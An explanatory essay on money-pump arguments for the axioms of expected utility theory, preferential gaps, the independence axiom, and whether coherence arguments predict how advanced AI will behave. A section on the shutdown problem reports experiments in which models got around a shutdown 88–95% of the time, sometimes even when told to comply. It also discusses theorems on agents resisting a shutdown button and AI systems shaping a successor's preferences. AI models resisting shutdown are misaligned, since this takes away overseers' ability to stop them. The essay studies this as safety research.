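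This assumes that when you are indifferent between two options, making one slightly worse always leads you to prefer the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that this assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. The book gives an alternative that uses three gambles on the same three events. Let A be three lumps, B one lump and C two lumps.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
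| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The first gamble gives you something better than the second does in event 1, and something at least as good in the other two events. If you prefer gambles that are better in this sense, you must prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Most people who doubt transitivity don't object to comparing gambles this way, so the alternative version is more persuasive. Both versions assume that your preferences are complete.

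There is also a money pump against agents who violate independence, and it relies heavily on Decision-Tree Separability. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. Suppose you prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. You hold a gamble that will almost certainly give you two bars but will otherwise kill you. You would pay some fixed amount to have the two bars for certain, however small the risk of death. The exploiter can therefore collect a fixed sum for removing a risk that is as close to zero as you like.

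The gamble you started with was a little worse than the safe version you bought, so you have not quite paid for something you could have kept for free. To complete the argument, Gustafsson needs the further principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He finds this compelling, though perhaps less so than the principle behind the ordinary pumps. The doubt seems justified, since someone who thinks death infinitely worse than losing a candy bar will regard the payment as a bargain. In the mirror-image case, the agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a prize. If the prize is infinitely better than the alternative, the agent should presumably pay any finite amount for that chance, which looks fanatical.

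### The argument against preferential gaps

Gustafsson's argument for completeness uses none of the other axioms, but the arguments for transitivity, the standard form of independence and continuity all assume completeness. Those three arguments therefore lose a premise if a rational agent can have preferential gaps.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives an example in which you could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry would be more fulfilling, and you have no exact rate for trading pay against fulfilment. Let A be the job as a lawyer, A+ the same job with an extra dollar of salary, and B the job as a poet. You prefer A+ to A, but you have no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B. If you were indifferent between A and B, you would prefer A+ to B. No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant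 having equal utility, A and A+ would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, but you prefer A+ to A.

Now suppose an agent with these preferences starts with A+ and knows that it will have two chances to swap:

```
Choice 1
├── keep A+ ─────────────────────> ends with A+
└── swap A+ for B
    └── Choice 2
        ├── keep B ──────────────> ends with B
        └── swap B for A ────────> ends with A
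```

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may make both. It then has A when it could have kept A+, so it has followed a dominated strategy. But its preferences don't require it to make either swap, and an exploiter who tried this might end up only trading B for A+.

*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that the first swap is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep B. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational if the preferences themselves are not. The second cannot be, because A+ is gone by then and the agent has no preference between the two remaining options. The first must therefore be irrational, and its irrationality cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later. Under the resulting principle of precaution, an agent should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and could not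 leave it with anything better.

The principle makes a new pump possible. An agent that holds A receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

| Offer | What the agent gets in exchange for A |
|---|---|
| 1 | A less one dollar |
| 2 | A less two dollars |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B less one dollar |

Suppose the agent still has no preference between the two jobs when either is made worse by a dollar or two. At the fourth offer, it might either keep A or take B less a dollar, so by the principle of precaution it should take B at the third offer. At the second offer, it has no preference between A less two dollars and the B it now expects, so it might take either. By precaution again, it should take A less one dollar at the first offer. It therefore pays a dollar for a job it could have kept for free, and this time its preferences and the principle together require it to do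 so.

The weak point seems to be the principle of precaution. It applies even to an agent that is certain it would keep B at the second choice in the tree, and that agent has nothing to be cautious about. Gustafsson replies that an agent can be certain it would keep B without having any reason to keep it at that point. Francis and Gustafsson grant that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic preferences.

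### Remembering what one turned down

Defenders of preferential gaps answer that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the tree above, such an agent will not swap B for A after giving up A+ for B. In the series of four offers, it will not accept B less a dollar after refusing B, so it knows that it can refuse everything and keep A, and it has no reason to pay at the start.

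The policy never forces the agent to choose something it likes less, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the decision tree, and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down X and later has to choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z goes against the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X by transitivity, so both options are worse than X. An agent using backward induction would have foreseen this and would not have turned down X.

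In a mirror-image case, the agent starts with A and can swap it for B and then B for A+. If it keeps A, it misses an available improvement. It therefore also needs to look ahead and avoid choosing an option when some available plan is certain to lead to a better one.

A more general rule has both features. The agent considers the plans still open to it and sets aside any that is worse than another, along with any that it likes exactly as much as one it has set aside. It may choose freely among the rest, except that it must not pick one that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Theorems show that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss that it could foresee and never passes up a sure gain. The theorems cover decision trees with chance events. Instead of full transitivity, they require only that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, ends with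 one that the agent strictly prefers to the first. For agents that use backward induction, the guarantee holds even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it, as it might when a predictor is involved.

Gustafsson has objected to this kind of policy in an online exchange with one of its defenders. When the agent chooses between B and A, it can no longer have A+. Neither remaining option is worse than the other, so the agent has no reason at that point to rule out A. The policy makes the choice depend on an option that is no longer available, which Decision-Tree Separability forbids. Gustafsson adds that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, since complete preferences could also prevent them.

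This objection is serious if the question is what rationality requires, and it depends on whether Decision-Tree Separability is true, which is also the central issue for independence. It is less serious if the question is whether a machine with preferential gaps will lose money. A designer can build the policy into the machine, which will then avoid these losses whether or not rationality requires the policy. *Money-Pump Arguments* notes that following such a plan violates Decision-Tree Separability only if one also claims that rationality demands it. The agent has no preference between keeping B and taking A, so it is free to keep B every time.

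### Would an agent close its own gaps?

Even if an agent with preferential gaps can avoid losses, it might do better without the gaps. The argument for this treats the agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any trade. Suppose one member ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, while the other ranks A+ above A and A above B. Both prefer A+ to A, but they disagree about B, so the committee has the gaps described above. The second member vetoes trades from A to B, and the first vetoes trades from B to A+.

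Both members would gain from a deal in which the second allows some trades from A to B and the first allows some from B to A+. Suppose that without the deal the committee would end up with A 40 times in 100, B 30 times and A+ 30 times. If the deal turns ten of the As into Bs and ten of the Bs into A+s, the totals become 30 for A, 30 for B and 40 for A+. The net effect is to replace ten As with A+s, which both members prefer. On this view, an agent with gaps of this kind has a reason to commit itself to choices that fill them in, and it will come to behave like an expected utility maximiser.

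The deal helps only because the committee judges each trade in isolation. An agent that sees it can go from A to B and then to A+ will make both trades without a deal. An agent that cannot see this will not notice the missed gain and so will have no reason of its own to change, although a designer or a training process that penalises missed gains might change it. Real agents often expect further trades without knowing which ones. They can handle this by assigning probabilities to the possible trades, as any planner must.

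Filling in a gap does not always reduce missed gains either. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to pick A or B. Half the time, picking B would have led to A+, an improved version of A, and the other half, picking A would have led to B+, an improved version of B. If the agent picks A with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so a firm preference for A or B would make no difference. The committee argument therefore depends on some trades being more likely than others, which is often true but is a fact about the environment rather than a requirement of coherence.

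It is harder to dismiss the worry that an agent could lose the gaps in its preferences without resisting. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because an agent that comes to want something else will stop pursuing what it wants now. This reason does not obviously extend to gaps. If an agent has no preference between A and B, acquiring a preference for A will only lead it to choose A over B, and it currently has no objection to that.

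### Gaps and the shutdown button

Preferential gaps matter to AI safety because they may offer a way to build agents that do not resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent uses backward induction and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises a second theorem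 as showing that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

An agent with complete preferences can avoid wanting either to hasten or to delay its shutdown only by being exactly indifferent about the timing, and any small improvement on one side destroys that indifference. A preferential gap, where the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, survives small improvements. A delivery robot could therefore prefer five deliveries to four when both days end with a shutdown at 5 p.m., and ten to nine when both end at 8 p.m., yet have no preference between any day that ends at 5 and any day that ends at 8. It would work hard until someone pressed the shutdown button, and would not give up anything to change when that happened. If every capable agent had to have complete preferences, this design would be impossible or would not last.

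Gaps alone do not make the robot safe, because it might still interfere with the button even if it has no preference either way. It might also settle at the start on a plan to stay on until 8, and then defend that plan. Thornley's proposal therefore adds rules for choosing between lotteries, so that the robot is unwilling to give anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another.

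One of Francis and Gustafsson's examples suggests why these extra rules are necessary. You can have a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or a fair coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. You might have no preference between the first job and either of the others. But the coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects, so you would presumably prefer the first job to the toss. You can therefore prefer one lottery to another even if you have no preference between any of the outcomes. A robot with gaps between all 5 p.m. days and all 8 p.m. days could likewise prefer one lottery between shutdown times to another, and act on that preference, unless its designers prevent it.

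Francis and Gustafsson also defend such preferences in a case where every comparison of final outcomes falls in a preference gap, meaning you neither prefer one outcome nor are indifferent between them. One gamble makes you a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other makes you a poet with an extra dollar on heads and a lawyer with an extra dollar on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, you have no preference between the two results. But the second gamble gives you the same chance of each career plus an extra dollar, and they argue that you should prefer it. They leave open whether incomplete preferences are rational. If their argument is right, an agent with incomplete preferences must still satisfy strong principles about risk.

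Benavoli and colleagues argue for incompleteness in the person's preferences rather than the machine's. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually require a choice even when the person can't compare the two. That person may choose differently on different days. A machine that assumes complete preferences will treat this as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to her. They conclude that the machine's model of human preferences must allow for options that people can't compare.

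For shutdown itself, they give up continuity instead. In their design, obeying a shutdown instruction has absolute priority over every other task, so no gain elsewhere can compensate for evading it. Gustafsson directs his near-pump at preferences of this kind. The machine would give up a fixed amount of useful work to remove an arbitrarily small chance of disobeying. A designer might accept that loss for safety, but in a world where no action is perfectly safe, the machine could devote all its effort to ever smaller risks.

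Thorstad is sceptical of the whole approach. He accepts most of Thornley's assumptions for the sake of argument but questions whether the theorem shows that shutdown is a serious obstacle. His dog drops disgusting things when told to, although it would rather eat them. He distinguishes what the dog prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given the request, and an artificial agent's preferences might depend on requests in the same way. He also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse.

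How much performance is worth giving up depends partly on how strongly agents resist shutdown without special measures. The evidence Thorstad reviews is mixed. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked on a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions. All the models date from 2025, and none faced a task in which staying on would have caused serious harm.

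## The independence axiom and the branches that did not happen

An agent whose preferences are complete and transitive can rank all lotteries, but it need not rank them by expected utility. It might use another score, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcome. Independence is the axiom that makes the score a probability-weighted average. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay, argues that a rational agent can do without the axiom.

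### Why value becomes linear in probability

Suppose the delivery robot can shift one percentage point of probability from "smashed" to "on time". An expected utility maximiser values this shift the same whether it cuts the chance of a smash from 50% to 49% or from 1% to zero, because expected utility is linear in probability.

Independence has this effect because it requires a robot that is indifferent between two lotteries to stay indifferent when each is mixed with a third in the same proportions. Suppose the robot is indifferent between L and M. Mixing each of them with M shows that any mixture of L and M is exactly as good as M. If we draw lotteries as points on a page, the ones the robot likes equally therefore lie along straight lines. Mixing L and M with another lottery N shrinks the line between them towards N without turning it, so the lines for different levels of value are parallel.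 A weighted sum produces the same pattern of straight, parallel lines.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to the axiom in 1953. Imagine a draw with 100 equally likely tickets and four gambles on the result:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
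| 11% gamble | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10% gamble | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble, but prefer the 10% gamble to the 11% gamble. No utility function fits both preferences. Give $0 a utility of zero. Preferring the sure million then requires

u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.89 · u($1M), so 0.11 · u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M)

while preferring the 10% gamble requires 0.10 · u($5M) > 0.11 · u($1M). It doesn't help to suppose that extra millions matter less and less, because the contradiction holds whatever the two utilities are. Within each pair, the gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so by independence those tickets should make no difference.

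Other scoring rules do fit the pattern. One starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each further gain in utility, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. If the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M are 0, 1 and 2, the sure million scores 1 and the mixed gamble 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, while the 11% gamble scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10% gamble 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. Most rules of this kind began as descriptions of how people behave, as Elliott Thornley notes in a comment on the essay, but the philosopher Lara Buchak defends one version as rational.

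Daniel Ellsberg's paradox has the same structure but involves unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No credences fit both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite.

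*On The Independence Axiom* defends the Allais pattern as a sensible response to the whole gamble, because giving up a certain million differs from slightly lowering a chance that was already small. The essay also argues that someone with a large safety net can take more risk elsewhere. A commenter pointed out that this second argument gets the pattern backwards, because people play safe when tickets 12 to 100 pay a million and take the risk when those tickets pay nothing. The defence therefore has to rest on the special value of certainty.

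### Hammond's theorem

Intuitions about these gambles conflict, so defenders of independence have looked for an argument that does not depend on them. The economist Peter Hammond gave the most influential one in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) and restated it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). It compares a choice that an agent makes in advance with one that it makes partway through:

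```
Draw a ticket
├── tickets 12–100 ──> nothing
└── tickets 1–11 ────> choose
                       ├── A: $1M for certain
                       └── B: a 10-in-11 chance of $5M
```

Before the draw, planning to take A amounts to holding the 11% gamble, and planning to take B amounts to holding the 10% gamble. An agent that follows its plans will therefore end up with the same lottery whether it chooses between the gambles in advance or waits and chooses between A and B.

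Suppose one of the first eleven tickets comes up. If the agent judges its choice only by the outcomes it can still reach, the 89 losing tickets are irrelevant, and it chooses as it would if someone offered it A or B. So it prefers the 10% gamble to the 11% gamble only if it prefers B to A.

The same argument applies if tickets 12 to 100 pay a million. Planning to take A then amounts to holding the sure million, and planning to take B amounts to holding the mixed gamble. The agent prefers the sure million only if it prefers A to B. Someone who makes the usual Allais choices would therefore have to prefer both B to A and A to B. The argument doesn't depend on the particular prizes or odds, so the two premises entail independence in general.

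The premise about what the agent can still reach is Decision-Tree Separability, and the money pumps also rely on it. *On The Independence Axiom* calls this premise consequentialism, while Hammond calls it consistency. He uses "consequentialism" instead to mean that the shape of a decision tree makes no difference if the same lotteries are available.

Hammond also assumes that the agent's rule covers every finite tree and always names at least one acceptable option. He derives completeness and transitivity, as well as independence, from his premises. These three conditions, together with continuity, yield expected utility maximisation. Because completeness rules out preferential gaps, the theorem is also an argument against them.

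### Which agents the pump catches

An agent might prefer A to B when choosing directly between them, but prefer the 10% gamble to the 11% gamble. Whether an exploiter can profit from these preferences depends on how the agent makes a series of choices.

Suppose the agent starts with the 11% gamble. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to replace A with B for $100, which would give the agent the 10% gamble. If one of the first eleven tickets comes up, the exploiter will offer to change B back into A for another $100. A naive agent picks the plan it likes best without considering whether it will follow through. It pays $100, intending to keep B. If it then learns that one of those eleven tickets has come up, it prefers the certain million and pays again. It ends up with what the original gamble would have given it, minus $200 if one of those tickets came up and $100 otherwise.

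A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by backward induction. It sees that it would later swap back and gain nothing from the first payment, so it refuses to pay. *On The Independence Axiom* originally concluded that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. Thornley objected that such agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the author added a note accepting the correction.

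The pump that catches them, which *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out in general form, charges for protection from a later offer. This time the agent starts with the 10% gamble:

```
Choice 1
├── pay $100 ──> keeps the 10% gamble, with no later offer
└── refuse
    ├── tickets 12–100 ──> nothing
    └── tickets 1–11 ────> Choice 2
                           ├── keep B
                           └── swap B for A
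```

The agent knows that it would swap at choice 2, so refusing to pay would leave it with the 11% gamble, and paying would leave it with the 10% gamble less $100. It prefers the latter, so it pays. But it could have had the 10% gamble for free by refusing both offers, which would have left it $100 better off whichever ticket came up.

A resolute agent, in Edward McClennen's 1990 sense, adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even where it would choose differently without the plan. It refuses to pay and keeps B, so it loses nothing.

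| Agent | When offered two paid swaps | When charged to prevent a later offer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays once or twice for the gamble it began with | Does not pay, but abandons its plan |
| Sophisticated | Refuses | Pays $100 for what it could have kept |
| Resolute | Pays once for a gamble it prefers, and keeps it | Refuses both offers |

These examples assume that the agent prefers a certain $1M to a 10-in-11 chance of $5M, which the Allais choices alone do not imply. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, avoids this assumption by generalising an argument of Howard Raiffa's. In the argument, a fair coin decides which of the two Allais choices the agent faces. If the agent pays $100 for the option it prefers in each case, its overall chances are 50% of $1M, 5% of $5M and 45% of nothing, less the $100. Taking the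 other option in each case would have given it the same chances without the $100 payment.

The pumps still establish less than the full axiom. They show that adding a shared part to two lotteries must not reverse a preference between them, but independence also rules out turning that preference into indifference. Gustafsson illustrates the gap with a deliberately implausible theory, on which a lottery's score is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a "cancelling" one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome scores higher than a neutral one, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both lotteries score zero. Someone who follows this theory never reverses a preference in the way the pumps need, but does not maximise expected utility. To exclude such cases, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and a principle about dominated lotteries.

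### Can an agent rationally stick to its plan?

Independence follows from two premises together, so an agent can violate it and still follow through on its plans if it gives up separability. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends this. The essay compares the resolute agent to anyone who keeps a commitment that was worth making but has become a burden.

*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that resolute choice loses its appeal once its workings are spelled out. At choice 2, the resolute agent holds B and could swap it for a certain million dollars. If it wants to swap but keeps B anyway, it acts against a preference that already reflects everything it cares about. If adopting the plan made it stop wanting to swap, it escaped the pump by changing its preferences, which does not show that the original ones were rational. The agent's initial preference for the lottery the plan leads to was a reason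 to adopt the plan, but it is not a reason to keep B at choice 2, because the alternative is now a certain million, which the agent prefers to B, rather than the 11% gamble.

Perhaps the agent cannot depart from a plan once it has adopted it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people still seem able to break their plans. He adds that an ability to bind oneself would be an extra option missing from the tree, and that an exploiter could make it too expensive to use. These objections seem less decisive against a machine designed to carry out whatever plan it first selects, because it needs no extra option. But such a machine never really faces choice 2, so we can't infer from it how an agent that does face that choice should choose.

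Thornley put the dilemma about preferences to the essay's author, who replied that it misidentifies what the agent prefers. If an agent cares about the whole course of events, including what might have happened, it can want to keep B at choice 2 without having changed its mind. This is consistent, but it makes the agent's attitude to A and B depend on an 89% risk that is already over, and under separability a rational agent's choice cannot depend on that. The reply therefore mostly restates the disagreement.

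The essay's main example of such an agent is less convincing. In ergodicity economics, an approach associated with Ole Peters, an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. When gains and losses multiply its wealth, this is equivalent to maximising expected log wealth, which satisfies independence. The essay's author points out that the rule changes when gains and losses are fixed sums, so no single utility function covers both settings. But a commenter objected that sticking to a plan proves nothing here, since expected utility maximisers do so too. A convincing example would have to show the agent keeping to a plan that it would reject if it looked only at what lay ahead.

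The sophisticated agent loses $100 whatever happens. The resolute agent avoids that loss, but may have to keep a gamble that it would prefer to exchange if it were starting afresh. An expected utility maximiser has neither problem, because the plan it prefers at the start is also the one it prefers later. This is an advantage of independence, but it doesn't prove that rationality requires the axiom. Some philosophers look for a position in between, such as the policy of "wise choice" that Rabinowicz (2020) favours in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*. Like resolute choice, wise choice does without separability over time.

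### A couple who share a decision

The case against separability is more appealing when the unrealised branch matters to someone. In an example from Scott Garrabrant, Alice and Bob are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if Bob gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan already gives him an 80% chance of the outcome he likes most.

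This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference. Garrabrant's theory of geometric rationality permits this reversal. In the theory, the value of a lottery is the geometric average of the parties' expected utilities, which for two equally weighted parties is the square root of their product. Suppose Alice's utilities are 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.4 for Boston or California, and Bob's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.4 for Boston and 1 for California.

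| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The rule can also rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. If each partner assigns a utility of 1 to the city they prefer and 0 to the city the other prefers, both cities score 0, but a fair toss between them scores 0.5. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a toss to both of its outcomes.

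Suppose the job falls through and someone offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They decline because they still give weight to the 80% chance that Bob had. In this respect they are updateless, meaning that they carry out the policy that was best by their initial credences. Garrabrant thinks such agents undermine utility theory as a whole. In a couple, this attitude is easy to understand as fairness, but it is harder to see why an individual should be fair to a version of itself that never existed, unless its own desires compete as Alice's and Bob's do.

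### Describing outcomes more finely

Thornley makes a different objection to the Allais case. If you took the mixed gamble and drew ticket 1, you might be bitterly disappointed at having given up a certain million. "Nothing, with disappointment" is not the same outcome as "nothing", so your choices may not violate independence.

This explanation can be tested if the disappointment has to be a real feeling. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 without disappointment and −*d* with it, $1M has a utility of 1, and $5M has a utility of *x*. The usual Allais choices then maximise expected utility if *x* is more than 1.1 and *d* is more than 10*x* − 11. If $5M is worth 1.5 times as much to you as $1M, the disappointment must be more than four times as bad as getting $1M is good. A commenter proposed a test in which the money goes to a charity and you never learn the result, so you can't be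 disappointed by it. Thornley did not know of any study that had tried this.

If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, the axiom would rule nothing out, so *On The Independence Axiom* criticises the version people apply in practice, where outcomes are things like money or years of life. Hammond largely accepts the point about redescription. He agrees that his consequentialism becomes a tautology if anything can count as a consequence, and says it has meaning only once someone specifies which consequences matter. He would even let those consequences include an earlier resolution and whether the agent honoured it.

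Gustafsson has a stricter rule, on which outcomes differ only if it is rational to care about the difference. Disappointment presumably counts, since it is reasonable to want to avoid an unpleasant feeling. Having kept to a plan does not count, because having once decided to do something is no reason to do it now, and neither does having avoided a money pump. Gustafsson argues that disliking exploitation gives an agent no reason to refuse to pay even at choice 1, before it has lost anything. The agent already knows it will not keep the 10% gamble for free, he says, so it should treat that opportunity as gone.

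Someone who thinks it reasonable to care about branches that did not happen will reject Gustafsson's rule for the same reason they reject separability, so the money-pump arguments alone can't persuade them.

Redescribing the outcome protects independence partly by removing the comparisons that would test it. If it is reasonable for Alice and Bob to care about the chance he had, then "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance of California" is a different outcome from plain Atlanta, and the couple may satisfy independence after all. But this outcome can occur only where Bob had that chance, whereas the axiom is about what happens when the same outcome appears in different lotteries. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that outcomes which include information about the rest of the decision tree can belong only to certain trees, so the money pumps may no longer be possible.

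## From coherence arguments to artificial agents

Money pumps are arguments about what rationality requires. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used them to forecast what machines will do. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms is exploitable, meaning that some series of trades would lead it to a sure loss.
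2. Highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable.
3. So highly capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and will act as if they maximised expected utility.

Anyone who wants to use the conclusion also needs a fourth claim, that knowing a system acts this way helps us predict what it will do.

The conclusion is a predictive claim, so its truth does not depend on the normative one. Even if rationality permits agents to violate the axioms, competition might still eliminate the machines that do.

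### Is every violation exploitable?

The money-pump arguments don't fully support the first premise. Gustafsson found only a near-pump against agents that violate continuity, and Thornley has argued that an agent that violates completeness can avoid being money-pumped by remembering what it turned down.

One could repair the premise by supposing that capable systems will avoid near-pumps too, but it is unclear why they would. A system that counts suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers would regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would pay some fixed sum to remove any chance of it, however small. This doesn't make the system easy to exploit. If a stranger demands £100 to prevent infinite suffering, it can consider whether he is lying and whether the £100 would reduce the risk more if spent elsewhere.

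A more promising fix is to drop the doubtful axioms. Mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy neither continuity nor completeness, and a forecaster could use these, although fewer axioms rule out less behaviour. Alternatively, a forecaster could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as nobody later mistakes it for a result.

### What a machine gains by closing the loopholes

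In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the second premise as well. They cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

The benefits of coherence are limited because an exploitable agent loses nothing until someone offers it the trades. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the right goods. If an AI system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, people who have none of the mineral can do little to exploit it. The same series of choices could also arise by chance, but protection against the series that actually occur is a much smaller benefit than protection against every possible series.

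Satisfying the axioms also does not protect an agent from the ways people usually exploit each other. Fraudsters supply false information, employers use economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the other side. An adversary who finds that an AI system has no cyclic preferences can use one of these methods instead.

Some successful institutions can be money-pumped. Suppose one company director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because the cycles rarely cost them much or voting has other advantages.

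Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable procedure makes choices that comply with the axioms. Designers could also put the effort that compliance requires into something more useful, such as making the system better at finance.

Making preferences transitive has a less obvious drawback when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A transitive successor must lack one of these preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C instead. It will then give up resources to get A rather than C, which the original system considers a worse outcome. The original system therefore has a reason to keep the cycle in its successor's preferences.

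### The pressure that remains

Defenders of the forecast can reply that incoherence can be wasteful even if nobody deliberately exploits it. Levine (2026) sets out their case in *Math for AI Safety*. Competition may select for agents that are well described as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. AI agents are also mostly trained by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an objective from the start. Levine adds that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training. So training may well make an agent more coherent without revealing which goals it will pursue.

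Self-modification is another possible route. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, regard the loss as a reason to change, and have the power to alter its own preferences. The third condition might not hold, because an agent that has paid to go round a cycle of trades liked each trade it made and could conclude that the money was well spent.

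Developers can reform the agent instead, since they have power over it and their own reasons to dislike waste. But they mainly want its preferences to match theirs, and it is unclear how much wanting coherence adds to that motive.

Coherence arguments still support a weaker forecast, that training, competition and self-modification will probably push AI systems towards approximate coherence, most strongly in situations they meet often or where someone stands to gain from their mistakes. AI Impacts accepts that this pressure exists but says it may often be too weak to matter.

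### When any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that even if the forecast is right and a future system does act as if it maximised expected utility, this tells us nothing, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. His example is an agent that lies on the ground and twitches. If its utility function gives the highest value to exactly that sequence of twitches, the agent is a perfect maximiser.

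For example, suppose a robot starts in the first of three charging bays arranged in a ring. On each of three days it can either pay a coin to move to the next bay or stay put for free, so it has eight possible histories. If it pays every day, it ends up back in the first bay with three fewer coins, like the victim of a money pump. Yet paying every day is the best plan under a utility function that gives this history 1 and the other seven 0.

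The trick works only because utility may depend on the whole history. If utility instead depends only on where the robot ends up and how many coins it has, and more coins are always better, then paying every day is irrational, because never paying leaves the robot in the same bay with three more coins.

| What the robot's utility may depend on | Histories that maximise some such function |
|---|---|
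| The whole history | All eight |
| The final bay and the number of coins | Seven (all except paying every day) |
| The number of coins only | One (never paying) |

Defenders of coherence arguments answer the triviality objection by arguing that people who worry about a powerful AI system have in mind one that is effective at getting money, energy or some other result that matters to them, and most behaviour is not effective at getting such results. Someone can describe the twitching agent as a maximiser only by choosing its utility function after observing what it does.

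The reply works, but the table shows that knowing the robot cares about bays and coins excludes only one history in eight. As with the choice of corridor, we still need to know what the robot wants and believes. A robot that expected to get back double what it paid could pay every day even if it cared only about coins. The forecast therefore depends on independent evidence about what AI systems will want, perhaps from how developers train them.

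AI Impacts argues that becoming more coherent will tend to make an agent more goal-directed, even though coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directed behaviour. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. If it becomes more coherent, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than start to value some exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, much as a car gets further when two drivers with different destinations stop taking turns at the wheel. The argument is plausible for systems that begin with ordinary goals such as points or clicks, but it gives little reason to expect the same of systems that have no such preferences to begin with.

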